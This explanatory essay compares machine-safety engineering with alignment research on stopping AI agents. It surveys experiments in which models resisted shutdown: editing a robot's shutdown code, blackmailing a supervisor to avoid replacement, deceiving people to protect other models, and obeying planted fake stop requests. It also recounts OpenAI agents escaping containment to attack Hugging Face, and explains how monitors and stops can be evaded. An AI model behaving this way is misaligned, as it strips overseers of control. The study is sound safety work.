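Making an agent ignore the chance of a stop can also make it ignore the stop's consequences. Hudson calls a goal interruptible only if the chance of an interruption partway through an action never changes which actions are best. A robot with such a goal would drive as fast through an aisle where workers often press the stop button as through one where they never do. A machine-safety engineer would want it to go slowly enough to stop safely wherever someone might press the button. A designer can meet both aims by building a speed limit into the original goal,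 so that it always applies. Hudson suggests handling harmful shutdowns this way.

The test results so far also fall well short of what engineers expect. SIL 1, the lowest band, allows a rarely used safety function to fail on at most one demand in ten, while even the best model in Cullen and colleagues' main test paid to delay its shutdown in 66% of answers. The comparison is rough because the model wasn't responding to a demand to stop.

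These designs differ most from a press's brake in what happens after a fault. The brake goes on when its power supply fails, whatever the rest of the machine is doing. Except for safe interruptibility, where a person forces the action, the designs rely on the agent's own goals or judgement, which may be faulty or changed by an attacker. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine, for every agent that someone has tampered with, whether it will ever break the safety rules. But a developer can check an agent over a limited number of steps, and so could in principle certify it for a fixed period, as an inspector does with a boiler.

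In engineering terms, the worry is a common-cause failure. If the same training flaw gives an agent a dangerous goal and keeps it from becoming neutral about shutdown, the neutrality training adds no protection.

Thornley expects neutrality to survive some training failures that corrupt other goals, because it is a simple trait and developers can reward it accurately. They can see exactly how long each run lasted, whereas they may misjudge the quality of the work. Cullen and colleagues treat Thornley's expectation as a hypothesis and plan to test it by comparing how well neutrality and other trained traits persist in unfamiliar situations.

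## Experiments on language models told to stop

Since 2025, several research groups have given language models a task, told them partway through that they were about to be shut down, and recorded how they responded. Some models interfered with the shutdown in most trials, but almost never did so after the researchers changed a sentence or two of the instructions. Researchers therefore disagree about how much the results reflect the models rather than the design of the tests.

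### Arithmetic problems and a shutdown notice

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of simple maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, it learned that the next fetch would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems.

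Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. He doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when told to comply even if that interfered with its task, and in 2% when the message put shutdown above every other instruction.

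Developers can also give instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message and which normally carries more authority. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports that Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 92.6% of trials with no instruction about shutdown and in 97% with one in the system prompt. This is a problem for companies, because the system prompt is the natural place for a rule that should apply to every user.

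### What clearer instructions changed

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models couldn't tell whether the task or the shutdown took priority. They rebuilt the test and ran it 1,000 times per condition on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure than Schlatter and colleagues, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately fetched the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. It failed if it looked around the computer first or tried to submit its answers early.

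| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Model told that a shutdown notice may come and that it must comply | 84% |
| Model told that complying takes precedence over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model also learns that a newer model will replace it and that it will be wiped | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

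OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 trials each. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small replication from a one-week project in December 2025. With the instruction in the system prompt, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in the original experiment. With wording based on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's, it resisted in none. Zero failures in 100 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3%.

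Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it was often confused about its situation. In 89% of the runs where it was told to comply and didn't, its reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers compares this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game early may assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle.

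The two sets of results conflict less than they seem. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, the model that resisted shutdown the most, and a plain instruction in the user's message had already reduced o3's rate of resistance to 2%. They also tried Schlatter and colleagues' clearer instructions in their version of the test, and those instructions worked less well than their own. An operator can't assume that a shutdown instruction will work just because a person finds it clear.

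Both teams attribute the resistance to the unfinished task rather than to a wish to survive, but they and their readers disagree about how worrying that is. Rajamanoharan and Nanda see a risk of accidents caused by unclear instructions, and no strong evidence that models pursue an agenda of their own. One reader objected that the models had noticed that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, which is the reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts. On this view, an explicit instruction outweighs that reasoning only in the cases that someone thought to mention. One of the researchers replied that a goal from the prompt is much less dangerous than one the model carries from job to job, because people can override a prompted goal by telling the model what takes priority.

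Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task, which involved no serious harm, and that most of the resistance came from one model. He reads the results for the other twelve models largely as evidence against widespread resistance.

### A robot dog with a red button

Palisade Research, the organisation behind the arithmetic test, describes a demonstration with a robot dog in its *Technical Report*. A language model controlled the dog and had to patrol a room, which it saw through the dog's camera. If a person pressed a big red button in the room labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", the robot would shut down at its next action.

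When the model saw someone press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the code responsible for it. It did this in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 trials in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made interference less common in simulation but did not eliminate it. With only ten trials on the physical robot, the results are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, so the rate may be the same as in simulation.

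Pressing the button sent a signal to software that the model could edit before the shutdown took effect. Although it looked like an emergency stop, the button would not count as one under machine-safety rules, which require the stop to override everything else the machine does. A safety-rated controller also runs software, but the system it stops cannot rewrite that software.

A button that cut power to the motors would have stopped the robot dog whatever the model did to the code. The trials are therefore evidence that a model will sometimes interfere with a stop it can reach, but they did not test how reliable a properly built stop would be.

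### Ambiguity or persistence

This interference has three main explanations. The instructions may not make clear which one takes priority. The model may understand the instruction to stop but give more weight to finishing its task. Or it may prefer to keep operating, whether or not it has any work left.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda's last condition helps to test whether models prefer to keep running for its own sake. A model with that preference should have resisted shutdown even after handing in its answers, and none did. It is harder to tell whether models resisted because their instructions were ambiguous or because they persisted with the task, since a clearer instruction both removes doubt and gives the model a stronger reason to stop. Grok 4 still resisted shutdown 67% of the time after it had been told to comply even at the expense of its task, which fits persistence better than ambiguity.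 But a model that treated the whole situation as a puzzle might have behaved the same way.

A better test keeps the rule fixed and changes what the model gains by breaking it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) came close to this with seven simulated computing jobs, such as completing an analysis before the machine it runs on goes out of service. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, and came in eight versions, in most of which the shortcut was against the rules. In three jobs, the shortcut was to override a control that would pause or shut something down. Ten models did every version of every job three times, and took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

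In the basic version, the models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the official procedure could no longer complete the job, they took it in 37. Describing the job as critical did not change the count, and adding existential stakes lowered it by one. In two further versions that permitted the shortcut, the models took it in 17 runs when it helped with the job and in 1 when it didn't.

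These results favour persistence as the explanation. The version with the blocked procedure had explicit rules, and in most of the cases the researchers could confirm, the model had opened the relevant policy before breaking it. It had also usually tried the official procedure first. This resembles machine operators who bypass a guard because they can't do the job with it closed, and a similar remedy helped. In a follow-up with two Gemini models, the shortcut rate on the blocked version fell from 13 in 18 to 4 in 18 when the models had an approved way to report that they were stuck. A reminder of the policy worked equally well.

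The overall rate doesn't measure shutdown resistance, because it includes shortcuts such as taking credits from another team's budget. The behaviour was also concentrated in a few models. The two from Google's Gemini family accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Blocking the official procedure changed more than the incentive, since the result also depends on whether a model can carry out the shortcut.

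### Evidence for a preference to keep operating

The arithmetic test gives mixed evidence on this explanation. According to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*, Palisade's models resisted more often when they learned that they would never run again. Rajamanoharan and Nanda told their models that they would be wiped, and the models still complied every time. Both results could be right if models mildly prefer to keep running but a clear instruction easily outweighs that preference. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not rule out such a preference, but they consider their test too sensitive to wording to measure it.

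Anthropic's experiments on blackmail are a stronger case. In one, described in the system card (safety report) it published with Claude 4 in 2025, the model read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. News Ghana reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 84% of test cases.

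Anthropic then removed any conflict between the model's goals and the company's, and told the model that its replacement had the same goals. Most models still resorted to blackmail, according to a passage that a reader quotes in reply to Rajamanoharan and Nanda. Persistence at a task doesn't easily explain this, since the replacement would have continued the same work. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up.

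Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for self-preservation bias in models' advice instead of their actions. They asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement, with the same test scores both times. For example, a model might argue as the system in use that a one-point improvement doesn't justify switching, and then argue as the replacement that it does.

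Across 1,000 scenarios, most models reversed themselves in this self-serving way more than 40% of the time. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4. Giving models more time to reason reduced the reversals, as did presenting the replacement as a continuation of the model itself.

The reversals show that a model's assigned role affects its advice, but this could be ordinary role-play. A model asked to speak as the replacement may argue the replacement's case, as a debater argues for an assigned side. No model in this test was told to stop, and the replacement isn't running yet, so its arguments are for being switched on rather than for staying on.

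Models may also protect each other. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a working paper by Potter, Crispino and colleagues in which seven models were given a task that would lead to another model being shut down. All seven acted to protect the other model in at least some cases, using methods including deception and disabling the shutdown. This is hard to explain as persistence in completing a task, because protecting the other model meant failing the assigned one. It also isn't direct evidence of self-preservation, because the tested model wasn't the one facing shutdown.

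Potter and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the behaviour from human writing, or may be generally averse to harming other agents. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal I Can't Say That* (2026) raises the possibility that training against causing harm has generalised too broadly, so that a model treats deleting another model as a harm. If so, safety training could make an AI system less willing to help people stop a different one.

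*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduced IMPRESS, a benchmark of realistic workplace scenarios in which nobody asks for anything harmful, and tested 21 models on it. Across all scenarios, the models took a risky action, such as deceiving someone or leaking private data, 20.9% of the time. The rate was 15.8% in scenarios built around shutdown or new restrictions, and 26.0% in those where the temptation was to save effort. If models had a strong preference for continued operation, the threat of shutdown should have led to more bad behaviour than other pressures did.

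The 15.8% covers any risky action of the type a scenario was testing for, so it is not a rate of shutdown resistance. A model that leaked patient records while under threat of shutdown would count even if it then stopped when told. Another language model did the scoring, and people who checked 60 cases agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a risky action had occurred. Chen and colleagues think the lower figure may reflect the attention that safety training has given to shutdown. If so, the shutdown results are a poor guide to how models behave under pressures that their developers have emphasised less.

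### Stop requests that an agent can verify

A model told to stop may have good reason to doubt the request, since it could come from an attacker. An impostor, for example, persuaded the agent Ash to delete its own files. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, October 2026) addressed this by letting agents check a digital signature on the request.

To test how models respond to shutdown requests, the researchers took recordings of agents at work, cut them off partway, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to continue from there. The model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or check the request's signature before deciding. The recordings came from two standard sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. The researchers tested seven models with six kinds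 of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests.

The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran the two sets of programming tasks without the signature check, and planted fake stop requests in files and query results that the agent would read while working. Stopping for a fake request counted as an error. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

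| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

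Without the check, the models that stopped most readily for a genuine request were mostly also the easiest to stop with a fake one. A test that counted only failures to stop would have ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro well above Fable 5, even though anyone who could plant a sentence in a file could probably have stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the fake requests used the wording that models obeyed most often in genuine requests, so other wordings might have fooled them less.

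The signature can't be credited with all of the improvement, because in the runs with the check the model was also told who its trusted operator was and reminded that it could verify the request. Still, failures dropped a lot for most models, which suggests that doubt about the sender, or about what the message required, caused many of them.

Doubt about whether the shutdown request was genuine doesn't explain all of the failures. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of them came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine. Such failures made up about 0.9% of all responses on SWE-chat, 0.4% on Terminal-Bench and 0.2% on SWE-bench. Kimi K3 verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. In another test, it was told that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, and it took this as a reason to hurry.

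A separate model sorted the reasons that agents gave for carrying on. In 38.6% of failures on Terminal-Bench, the agent remarked that the request looked suspicious. In about a third of failures on SWE-chat, the agent put the task first or said it was nearly done. In half of failures on SWE-bench, the agent gave no reason. What a model writes may not be what caused its behaviour, but the stated reasons again point to ambiguity and persistence much more than to a wish to keep running.

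### Why these rates are not failure probabilities

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that their results could mislead if people treat them as estimates of risk in deployment. The same is true of the other studies' results, so an engineer could be misled by using any of these percentages as an AI agent's probability of failure on demand.

A failure probability is an average over the demands that a stop will face in use, but researchers choose the demands in an experiment. On SWE-chat, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in 6.1% of tests overall but in 18.2% of those with a direct request to stop. The other five kinds of request averaged about 3.7%. At a company where nine stops in ten were direct requests, the same model's expected failure rate would be nearly 17% (0.9 × 18.2 + 0.1 × 3.7). For Grok 4 in the arithmetic test, the rate ranged from 2% to 97% depending on the wording and its placement.

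Running one prompt a thousand times measures a model's behavior on that prompt precisely but gives very little information about its behavior on other prompts. A model that misreads a particular kind of request has what engineers call a systematic fault, which will recur whenever the model receives that kind of request.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The programming tasks scored above 0.9 even before the stop request. SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.43 before the request and 0.79 with it, close to the 0.81 the same judges gave transcripts from real use. SWE-chat is therefore the more realistic test, but the scores don't establish whether the tested models recognised it as a test.

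The researchers also counted different things. Schlatter and colleagues counted models that got past the shutdown, Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any delay, and Chen and colleagues counted several kinds of risky action. Biyani and colleagues recorded only a model's next response and blocked any commands it issued, so a decision to stop in their test does not prove that a running agent would have shut down. They also note that an agent would score as fully compliant if it talked its operator out of ever sending a request to stop.

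Records from real use would help, but they have similar gaps. Rogelberg cites a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found 698 cases of AI systems acting deceptively or against users' intentions in 180,000 transcripts. That is about 0.4%, but the count covers far more than shutdown, and the percentage would be a general rate only if the transcripts were typical of how people use AI.

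The chance that an agent disables a working stop, *d*, depends on both its willingness to interfere and what it can access, so even a perfect measure of willingness would not determine *d*.

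## Stops placed outside the agent's reach

Nobody can yet measure well how willing an agent is to interfere with its stop, but engineers can limit what the agent has access to. An external stop works through power, credentials, the network or hardware, and doesn't need the agent's cooperation. Machine builders have long let a complicated controller run the machine while putting the protection in a separate, simpler system that can overrule it.

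### A simple guard over a complicated controller

If engineers have only weak evidence that a component is safe, another part of the system has to compensate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, suggest a guard that checks the component's behaviour while it runs and is simple enough to verify thoroughly. The guard doesn't need a detailed model of the component. For example, a nuclear plant's protection system can rely on a few temperatures, pressures and flows instead of a detailed model of the reactor core. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that aircraft and railways use monitors in the same way, because a monitor limits how much of the system has to be highly trustworthy.

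Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of such guards in the company and national AI safety frameworks they examined. Those frameworks relied on testing and adjusting the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding the henhouse.

A well-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. It combines an advanced controller that nobody has verified, a simpler backup that engineers have verified, and a monitor that can switch between them. On the warehouse robot, it would work like this:

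1. The planner sends a speed and a direction.
2. The monitor, which has its own hardware and sensors, measures the robot's speed and the clear floor ahead.
3. It calculates where the robot could be by the next check if the planner gave the worst command the motors can carry out, and whether the backup could still stop the robot safely from there.
4. If it could, the planner's command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over the motors and brakes.

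Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the robot is moving at 2 metres per second. If the motors can add at most 1 metre per second each second, the robot could cover 0.2 metres before the next check and reach 2.1 metres per second. If it then takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it would need another 1.3 metres to stop. So the backup has to take over when the clear floor ahead falls to about 1.5 metres. If a person might be walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, that distance grows by 2 metres, to 3.5.

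This calculation does not depend on the planner's goals. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a version called Black-Box Simplex, made for controllers whose inner workings are unavailable. Most companies receive language models without access to their inner workings.

After an intervention, a person or a mechanism must decide when the advanced controller regains control of the motors. In *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025), the monitor returns control once the AI system recovers, although a quick, smooth handover can be difficult. If the planner might be working against the monitor, each automatic return also gives the planner another attempt. An engineer could instead require a person to approve the return, as with an emergency stop.

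A monitor enforces only the limits it is given. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures of modern aircraft to safety requirements that missed or misjudged a hazard. They report no accidents caused by a failure to check that a system met its requirements. Before the Boeing 737 crashes linked to the MCAS flight-control software, for example, the designers had not addressed the danger of a single faulty sensor.

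### Stopping when a signal disappears

Even a well-designed monitor stops working if its computer freezes. A watchdog timer, which is a small separate circuit, guards against this. It counts down towards zero, and the computer has to keep restarting the count. If the computer freezes, the count runs out and the watchdog resets the computer or cuts power to the motors.

The watchdog checks only that the signal keeps arriving. A planner that is steering a robot towards someone can still send the signal on time. Some watchdogs give the computer a small calculation and check the answer, which catches more faults but still does not check where the robot is going.

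A machine with a hold-to-run control moves only while a person keeps the control pressed, so it stops if they see a danger and let go, or if they collapse. Some versions also stop the machine when the person squeezes hard, because a frightened person may clench their hand instead of opening it. The control needs constant attention, so it would suit a technician moving a stalled robot but not a supervisor watching fifty robots all night.

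| Device | What it detects | What happens if its signal stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor with a trusted backup | A robot about to leave its safe range | The backup takes over and brakes | A hazard that nobody told it to check for |
| Watchdog timer | A computer that has frozen or crashed | It resets the computer or cuts the power | A computer that is running but giving dangerous commands |
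| Hold-to-run control | A person letting go | The machine stops | A button that someone has taped down |

In the warehouse, the robot's emergency stop button would cut power to the motors through its own wiring, and the monitor would run on a safety-rated controller the planner couldn't reprogram. Pressing the button would stop the robot whatever commands the planner sent. Palisade's robot dog lacked this separation because its button sent a signal to software the model could edit.

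The planner could still file a maintenance request asking a technician to disconnect the button, so the designer has to control that route too. The button also stops only one robot, so the supervisor has to act on the software to stop the planner itself.

### A model's output and the program that carries it out

Perez distinguishes a language model from the program that runs it. When someone asks a model to send an email, the model only writes a request. A program with access to the email account reads the request and sends the message. Likewise, if the model writes a command to delete its shutdown script, nothing happens until the program executes the command. The program is ordinary software, so ordinary measures can stop it whatever the model writes.

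This helps only if the program has narrow permissions. If it can run any command on the computer where the stop is installed, the model's output can still reach the stop.

A stop outside the agent's reach also doesn't depend on the model obeying. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested the opposite approach, placing stop messages in web pages for misbehaving agents to read. The messages worked only some of the time, and their success depended heavily on the model.

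A supervisor has several ways to stop the planner in the cloud. One is to revoke its credentials, the passwords and digital keys it uses with other services. This may not work at once, because some services accept a key until it expires without checking whether anyone has revoked it. If keys last an hour, the planner could go on issuing orders for up to an hour after that.

Closing an agent's network access can cut it off from every service at once, including any the supervisor didn't know about. But doing so doesn't cancel orders that other computers have already accepted.

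Ending the planner's process stops the program, but cloud systems often restart failed programs automatically to keep services available. The supervisor also has to turn off the restart, or a replacement may appear within seconds. Closing the network first would keep the planner from sending anything new while the supervisor completes these steps.

Expiring permissions would also have helped with the database migration. They resemble a watchdog if another program checks that nothing is wrong before renewing them, but are closer to a hold-to-run control if a person has to renew them.

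Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent, none of which guarantees a complete stop:

| Where to stop it | Who usually controls this | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Company using the agent | Other tools or routes the program can try |
| The program's server | Company using the agent, or its cloud provider | The chance to start the program elsewhere |
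| The model's servers | Model provider | The program, with requests already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, which export controls don't stop |
| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | Changes already made elsewhere, and possibly damaged logs |

Perez found no law in force that covers stops at the servers, processors or power supply. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, doesn't cover them either. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

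### Off-switches built into chips

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building a stop into the processors that run AI models. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block would do a simple but essential job, such as routing data, and would do it only while it had an allowance:

1. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on.
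2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, which could be a regulator.
3. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops doing its job.

Nobody can reuse an old licence, because each one is valid only for a fresh random number. The blocks stop by default because an "off" signal might never reach a chip that someone had hidden or disconnected from the internet. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100 chip.

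A broken network connection would also stop licences from arriving. Petrie therefore suggests making each licence last for days and delivering new ones by satellite link or physical storage device in an emergency. But chips could then keep running for days after the authoriser had decided to stop them. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but cause more needless stops. Briefly cutting the power would stop the chips without waiting for their licences to run out, because a chip's allowance returns to zero when it restarts.

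Petrie's main concern is people who steal chips or use them without permission, but the design could also help against an agent, because software running on the chip couldn't sign its own licences. The signing keys would need strong protection, since someone who stole them could license chips without limit, and if every copy were destroyed, the chips would stop for good. Petrie suggests keeping backups and requiring several parties to approve each use of the keys, but doesn't settle who should decide when to withhold a licence.

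Controls built into chips won't be available soon, since new chips take years to design and even longer to replace existing ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such controls as largely theoretical. Cloud providers can already suspend a customer's account, but the customer can move to a provider in a less regulated country or use its own computers.

### Interruptibility in the Singapore Consensus

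In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. The resulting 2026 Singapore Consensus includes a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents. One is interruptibility, which means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so.

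Under this principle, developers should build the stop outside the agent's reasoning, as a privilege of the system the agent runs on. They should also provide milder measures, such as slowing the agent down or isolating it. The companies that use agents decide how serious a problem must be before they apply each measure. Whoever controls the computers an agent runs on is responsible for halting it and, where necessary, undoing its effects.

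A machine-safety engineer would agree that the stop should be kept separate, but wouldn't expect an emergency stop to reverse what the machine has done. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed anyway. The companion report covers agents that malfunction or that people misuse or compromise, but not agents that pursue the wrong goals while working as built, which are the main concern of the shutdown problem.

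### Copies, backups and monitors that use AI

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that no actual red button can shut off AI. Companies can turn off individual servers, but the most capable systems run across many computers.

Suppose the planner has started 50 sub-agents, and the supervisor has a 99% chance of finding and stopping each one. If those chances are independent, the probability of stopping all of them is

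0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.61

The large number of blocks on Petrie's chip helps the defender, because an attacker has to defeat thousands of them. A large number of sub-agents makes the supervisor's job harder, because the supervisor has to find each one to stop it. A designer could avoid this search by making every sub-agent depend on one permission that only the supervisor's system can renew. Engineers usually try to eliminate common-cause failures, but one would be useful here because it would disable every copy of the agent.

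Giving each sub-agent its own monitor is not enough. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) warns that separate Simplex monitors can't ensure the safety of a whole system, because its components interact. For example, two warehouse robots could each stop with room to spare but together block both ends of an aisle.

The Simplex design also needs a backup that can take over. Braking may be enough for one robot, but if the warehouse supplies a hospital, stopping the planner could delay medicines. A simple dispatching program could keep the robots moving slowly on fixed routes. It's harder to find a backup for an agent that writes software or answers customers' questions, because no simple, verified program can do its work. Without a backup, a needless stop does more harm, so people need to be more certain of the danger before ordering one. Perez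 notes that California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

Some dangers are also hard to put into a simple rule. A sensor can measure the distance to a person, but not whether a customer wanted a file deleted. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate that checks agents' proposed changes to cloud systems before they take effect. The gate can enforce its procedure strictly, but its assessment of whether a change is sound is still probabilistic.

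Suppose an AI monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, the monitor will raise about 109 alarms, and about 100 of those will be false. Stopping the agent at every alarm would make it almost useless, so the company running it would probably ask people to review the alarms.

The monitor might also miss the same things as the agent, especially if both use the same model. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern in digital controls is a software fault shared by identical copies. The usual defence is to use different designs.

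People who review mostly false alarms may start to dismiss alarms without looking closely. An agent that can write to the reviewers could also persuade them that a real alarm is false. Perez describes exercises in which models undermined human oversight, and the reviewers' inattention and trust helped the models as much as their own skill did. A company can reduce this risk by giving reviewers a record of the agent's actions, stored where the agent can't edit it, instead of the agent's explanation.

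### Stopping OpenAI's agents in July 2026

A stop outside the agent's reach still does nothing until someone or something triggers it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when agents it had meant to isolate reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an AI research institute, found that about 700 agents attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

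In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI credited Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. Perez notes that they did this without knowing where the attack came from. Measures such as replacing stolen credentials work against any intruder, human or AI. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, and the attacking agents were still running at OpenAI.

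Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual model activity that at first had no apparent link to Hugging Face. Investigators found evidence of a link on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

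OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team dealt with the weaknesses it knew about, and the evaluations resumed.

One team had seen signs of unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But the leaders of the July response did not know that the agents had improvised a message board, or how much the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI could have halted the evaluations on either occasion, but the people deciding did not understand what the agents were doing.

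Finding everything that needed to stop also took time. OpenAI began halting the evaluations on 19 July. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models mainly responsible. They then found another version from the same family in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI concluded that no single control should be assumed to be fully robust, and that each security goal needs several independent controls. The news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and that work will pause automatically if the problem remains unresolved. Like a hold-to-run control, this rule stops the work when people don't act. But it still depends on detection, and the alert that led OpenAI to its agents came three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

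## Why each side finds the other naive

Both fields can find something to criticize in OpenAI's July incident. A safety engineer sees a company that had several warnings and left the decision to stop with people who didn't understand what they were seeing. An alignment researcher sees agents that escaped their containment while nobody used the means of stopping them.

The two fields have had little contact. In *Talk: Key Issues In Near-Term AI Safety Research* (2020), Englander said that many AI safety researchers don't know about the larger and older safety engineering community. The lack of knowledge is mutual. In *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"* (2024), a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list wrote that perhaps one or two of the people they knew on an AI standards project had any prior experience of AI technology.

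The warehouse planner is a test case for what each field says about the other. Suppose it files a work order for a technician to disconnect a robot's stop button, falsely citing a sensor fault. The technician disconnects the button. No component has failed, but the robot can no longer be relied on to stop.

### Whether to align the model or guard it

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call the alignment of opaque AI models an intractable problem. Engineers can vouch for conventional software because they know how it works. A language model has huge numbers of individually rare defects, which training removes only imperfectly. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to give up on "safe AI" and aim for the safe use of AI, which means treating the model as an untrusted black box and checking it from outside.

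This is good advice for the robot's movements, since a monitor on speed and distance doesn't depend on the planner's goals. The work order is harder to check, because someone has to judge whether the sensor fault is real. A designer could ban the planner from requesting any work on stop buttons, but the planner could still request a rewiring job that happened to cut a button's circuit. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that when a system relies mostly on a language model, the check will probably need AI as well. They ask for checkers that differ from the systems they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable.

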